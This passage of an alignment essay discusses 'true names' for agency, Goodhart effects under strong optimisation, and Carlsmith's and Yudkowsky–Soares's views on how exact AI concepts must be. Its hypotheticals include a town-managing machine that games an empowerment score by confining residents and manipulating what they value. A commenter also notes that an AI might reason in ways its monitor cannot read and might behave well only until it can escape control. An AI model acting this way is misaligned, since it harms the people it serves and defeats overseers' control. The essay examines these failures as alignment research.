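A commenter objected that nobody can confirm the mutual information in a physical device is exactly zero. Wentworth replied in the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?* that Goodhart problems come from poor generalisation, not from approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true value for every possible plan, the plan with the highest proxy value has a true value at most 2ε below the best available. In the worst case, the proxy is ε too high for the chosen plan and ε too low for the best one. The heavy-tailed errors in the table are dangerous because they have no such bound.

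Even a true name protects only the variables someone applies it to. If the internal signal and the radio leak have zero mutual information, a listener can still learn something from the sound of the device's fan. A true name for agency would likewise need a person or a rule to choose the frame.

Wentworth accepts that people sometimes succeed without a true name. Competition and reputation gave buyers decent nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. But people designed other markets and codes that failed badly, and without a theory they couldn't tell in advance which parts of a design mattered. He wants true names for optimisers and goals so that engineers can inspect a trained network for aims they didn't intend. He expects that people can discover these definitions because the same one should turn up in many different systems.

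No formal definition of agency yet holds under strong optimisation. Most of them misclassify something simple, such as a rock in a pipe or a ball in a valley, even without optimisation against them. The theorems on natural latents don't solve this problem, because they limit only the average disagreement between learners. If two yes-or-no latents disagree in one case out of 1,000, knowing one leaves at most 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the other, which would count as excellent agreement. But a machine that searches a million plans will find about 1,000 on which the latents disagree, and it may select those plans over the others.

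### "Preserve the agency of the people here"

Suppose engineers tell a machine that manages a town to preserve the agency of its residents. They have to give it some measure of agency, and they choose one that researchers call empowerment. In a world without chance, a person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes that the person's actions can bring about. The measure works well in ordinary cases. A prisoner scores lower than a free person, and locking a door or closing a road lowers the score. Under optimisation, it could fail as follows:

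1. The machine looks for cheap ways to keep the score up. It finds that a panel of 1,000 switches, each connected to a lamp, gives a resident 2^1000 possible outcomes, or 1,000 bits. It can now stop people from leaving the town and make up the loss with lamps.
2. The engineers change the measure to count only outcomes that the residents care about. The machine then persuades the residents to care about lamps.
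3. The engineers forbid it to change what residents care about. The machine now can't warn anyone that a bridge is unsafe, because the warning would change what people want to do.

To get past the third step, the engineers need a definition that separates good advice from manipulation, and an agent detector doesn't provide one. Demski has proposed counting something as an agent when an observer can predict the results of its actions better than the actions themselves. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) points out that a person whom an AI has brainwashed into maximising paperclips still passes this test if their plans are clever enough. Definitions that rely on compression could even favour brainwashing, because behaviour that serves one simple goal has a shorter description than behaviour that serves an ordinary mixture of goals. The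 detector is right to count the brainwashed person as an agent, but the instruction requires an acceptable connection between what people wanted before and what they want afterwards, which none of these definitions mentions.

The essay's author suspects that empowerment, manipulation and corrigibility have no true names, or none that would help with alignment. On this account, people think of the will as something that starts chains of causes but has no causes itself, and they call an action manipulated if its causes lead back to someone else's will. A machine that predicts people well will find causes behind every choice, so it will find nothing in the world that matches this idea of the will. If the author is right, these concepts are short only within a world model that a capable machine would come to reject.

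Several repairs also run into trouble:

- The AI could avoid changing what people would have wanted without it. Harms has suggested this as a stopgap, but it discourages useful information as well as manipulation.
- The AI could be indifferent to what people conclude. It would then be bad at explaining difficult things, since a good teacher tries to correct a student's mistakes.
- People could judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. But an AI with goals of its own could gradually change their judgement.

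The case against a true name is suggestive but incomplete. Most people accept that upbringing and hunger affect their choices, and they still distinguish a friend's advice from brainwashing. The distinction might depend on which causes lead to a choice, for instance whether the influence would still work if the person fully understood it. A definition along those lines wouldn't need an uncaused will, but nobody has stated one precisely enough to test it as Wentworth proposes.

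### How much exactness is needed

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a concept needs to be exactly right only if a machine optimises for it very hard. He is replying to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems will acquire strange goals in training and create a worthless world in pursuit of them. Carlsmith grants that slightly wrong long-term goals would probably be disastrous if an all-powerful optimiser pursued them. But he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he expects such systems to tolerate more error.

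Carlsmith compares recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs with producing the most cat-like image possible. A rough match with the human concept of a cat may be enough for the first task but not for the second. He suggests that refusing to lie or to resist shutdown is more like recognition, because the system uses the relevant concept to reject certain actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds. Kulveit emphasises that a search can find images that fool image classifiers, while Carlsmith emphasises that the same classifiers are often reliable enough in practice, even on unfamiliar photographs.

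Carlsmith also imagines an AI that has learned "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI will sometimes behave oddly, but the difference would cause a catastrophe only if it arose in situations the AI actually meets and led the AI to seize power. He notes that nobody has made a careful case that small errors in such concepts usually have that result. Developers can also limit what the AI is able to do, which leaves fewer dangerous plans for its concepts to rule out.

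For the town, this means asking the machine to do a limited job, such as running the water supply, and to reject any plan that takes away the residents' agency. A machine that isn't trying to raise an agency score has no reason to build panels of lamps. Even a crude definition of agency would rule out locking people in their homes to reduce demand for water.

Carlsmith acknowledges that the protection weakens if harmful plans are better at the main task. Suppose one plan in 100 is harmful, harmful plans save the most water, and the machine's concept wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 1,000. If the machine considers 100 plans, it will probably find one harmful plan and almost certainly reject it. If it considers a million, it will find about 10,000 harmful plans and accept about ten. It will then choose one of those ten, because they save the most water. Searching for the plan that saves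 the most water therefore selects for the concept's errors, just as searching directly for a high agency score would.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect this pressure to grow with intelligence, because a more capable system has more options and so keeps encountering situations unlike its training. Carlsmith replies that developers might increase a system's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then test it at that level before giving it more freedom. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superhuman systems whose motives nobody understands, and hopes that earlier systems can help researchers find an alternative.

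A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubted that rules of this kind would hold, because the planning that makes an AI useful would work against them. Corrigibility was originally meant to avoid that conflict altogether. If developers used a second AI to monitor the first one's reasoning, the first might, if clever enough, learn to reason in ways the monitor couldn't interpret. The commenter added that good behaviour so far is weak evidence, because a system that cared only about reward would also behave well for as long as it couldn't escape control.

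The commenter would rather make empowering the people in charge the AI's central goal, as Harms proposes. The AI would then have no separate task conflicting with its rules. But it would optimise hardest for its concept of empowerment, so the error that makes the concept include a panel of lamps would matter most. Harms hopes that a nearly corrigible AI would help correct its own goal, but this would work only if the AI still accepted the correction while acting on its mistaken concept.
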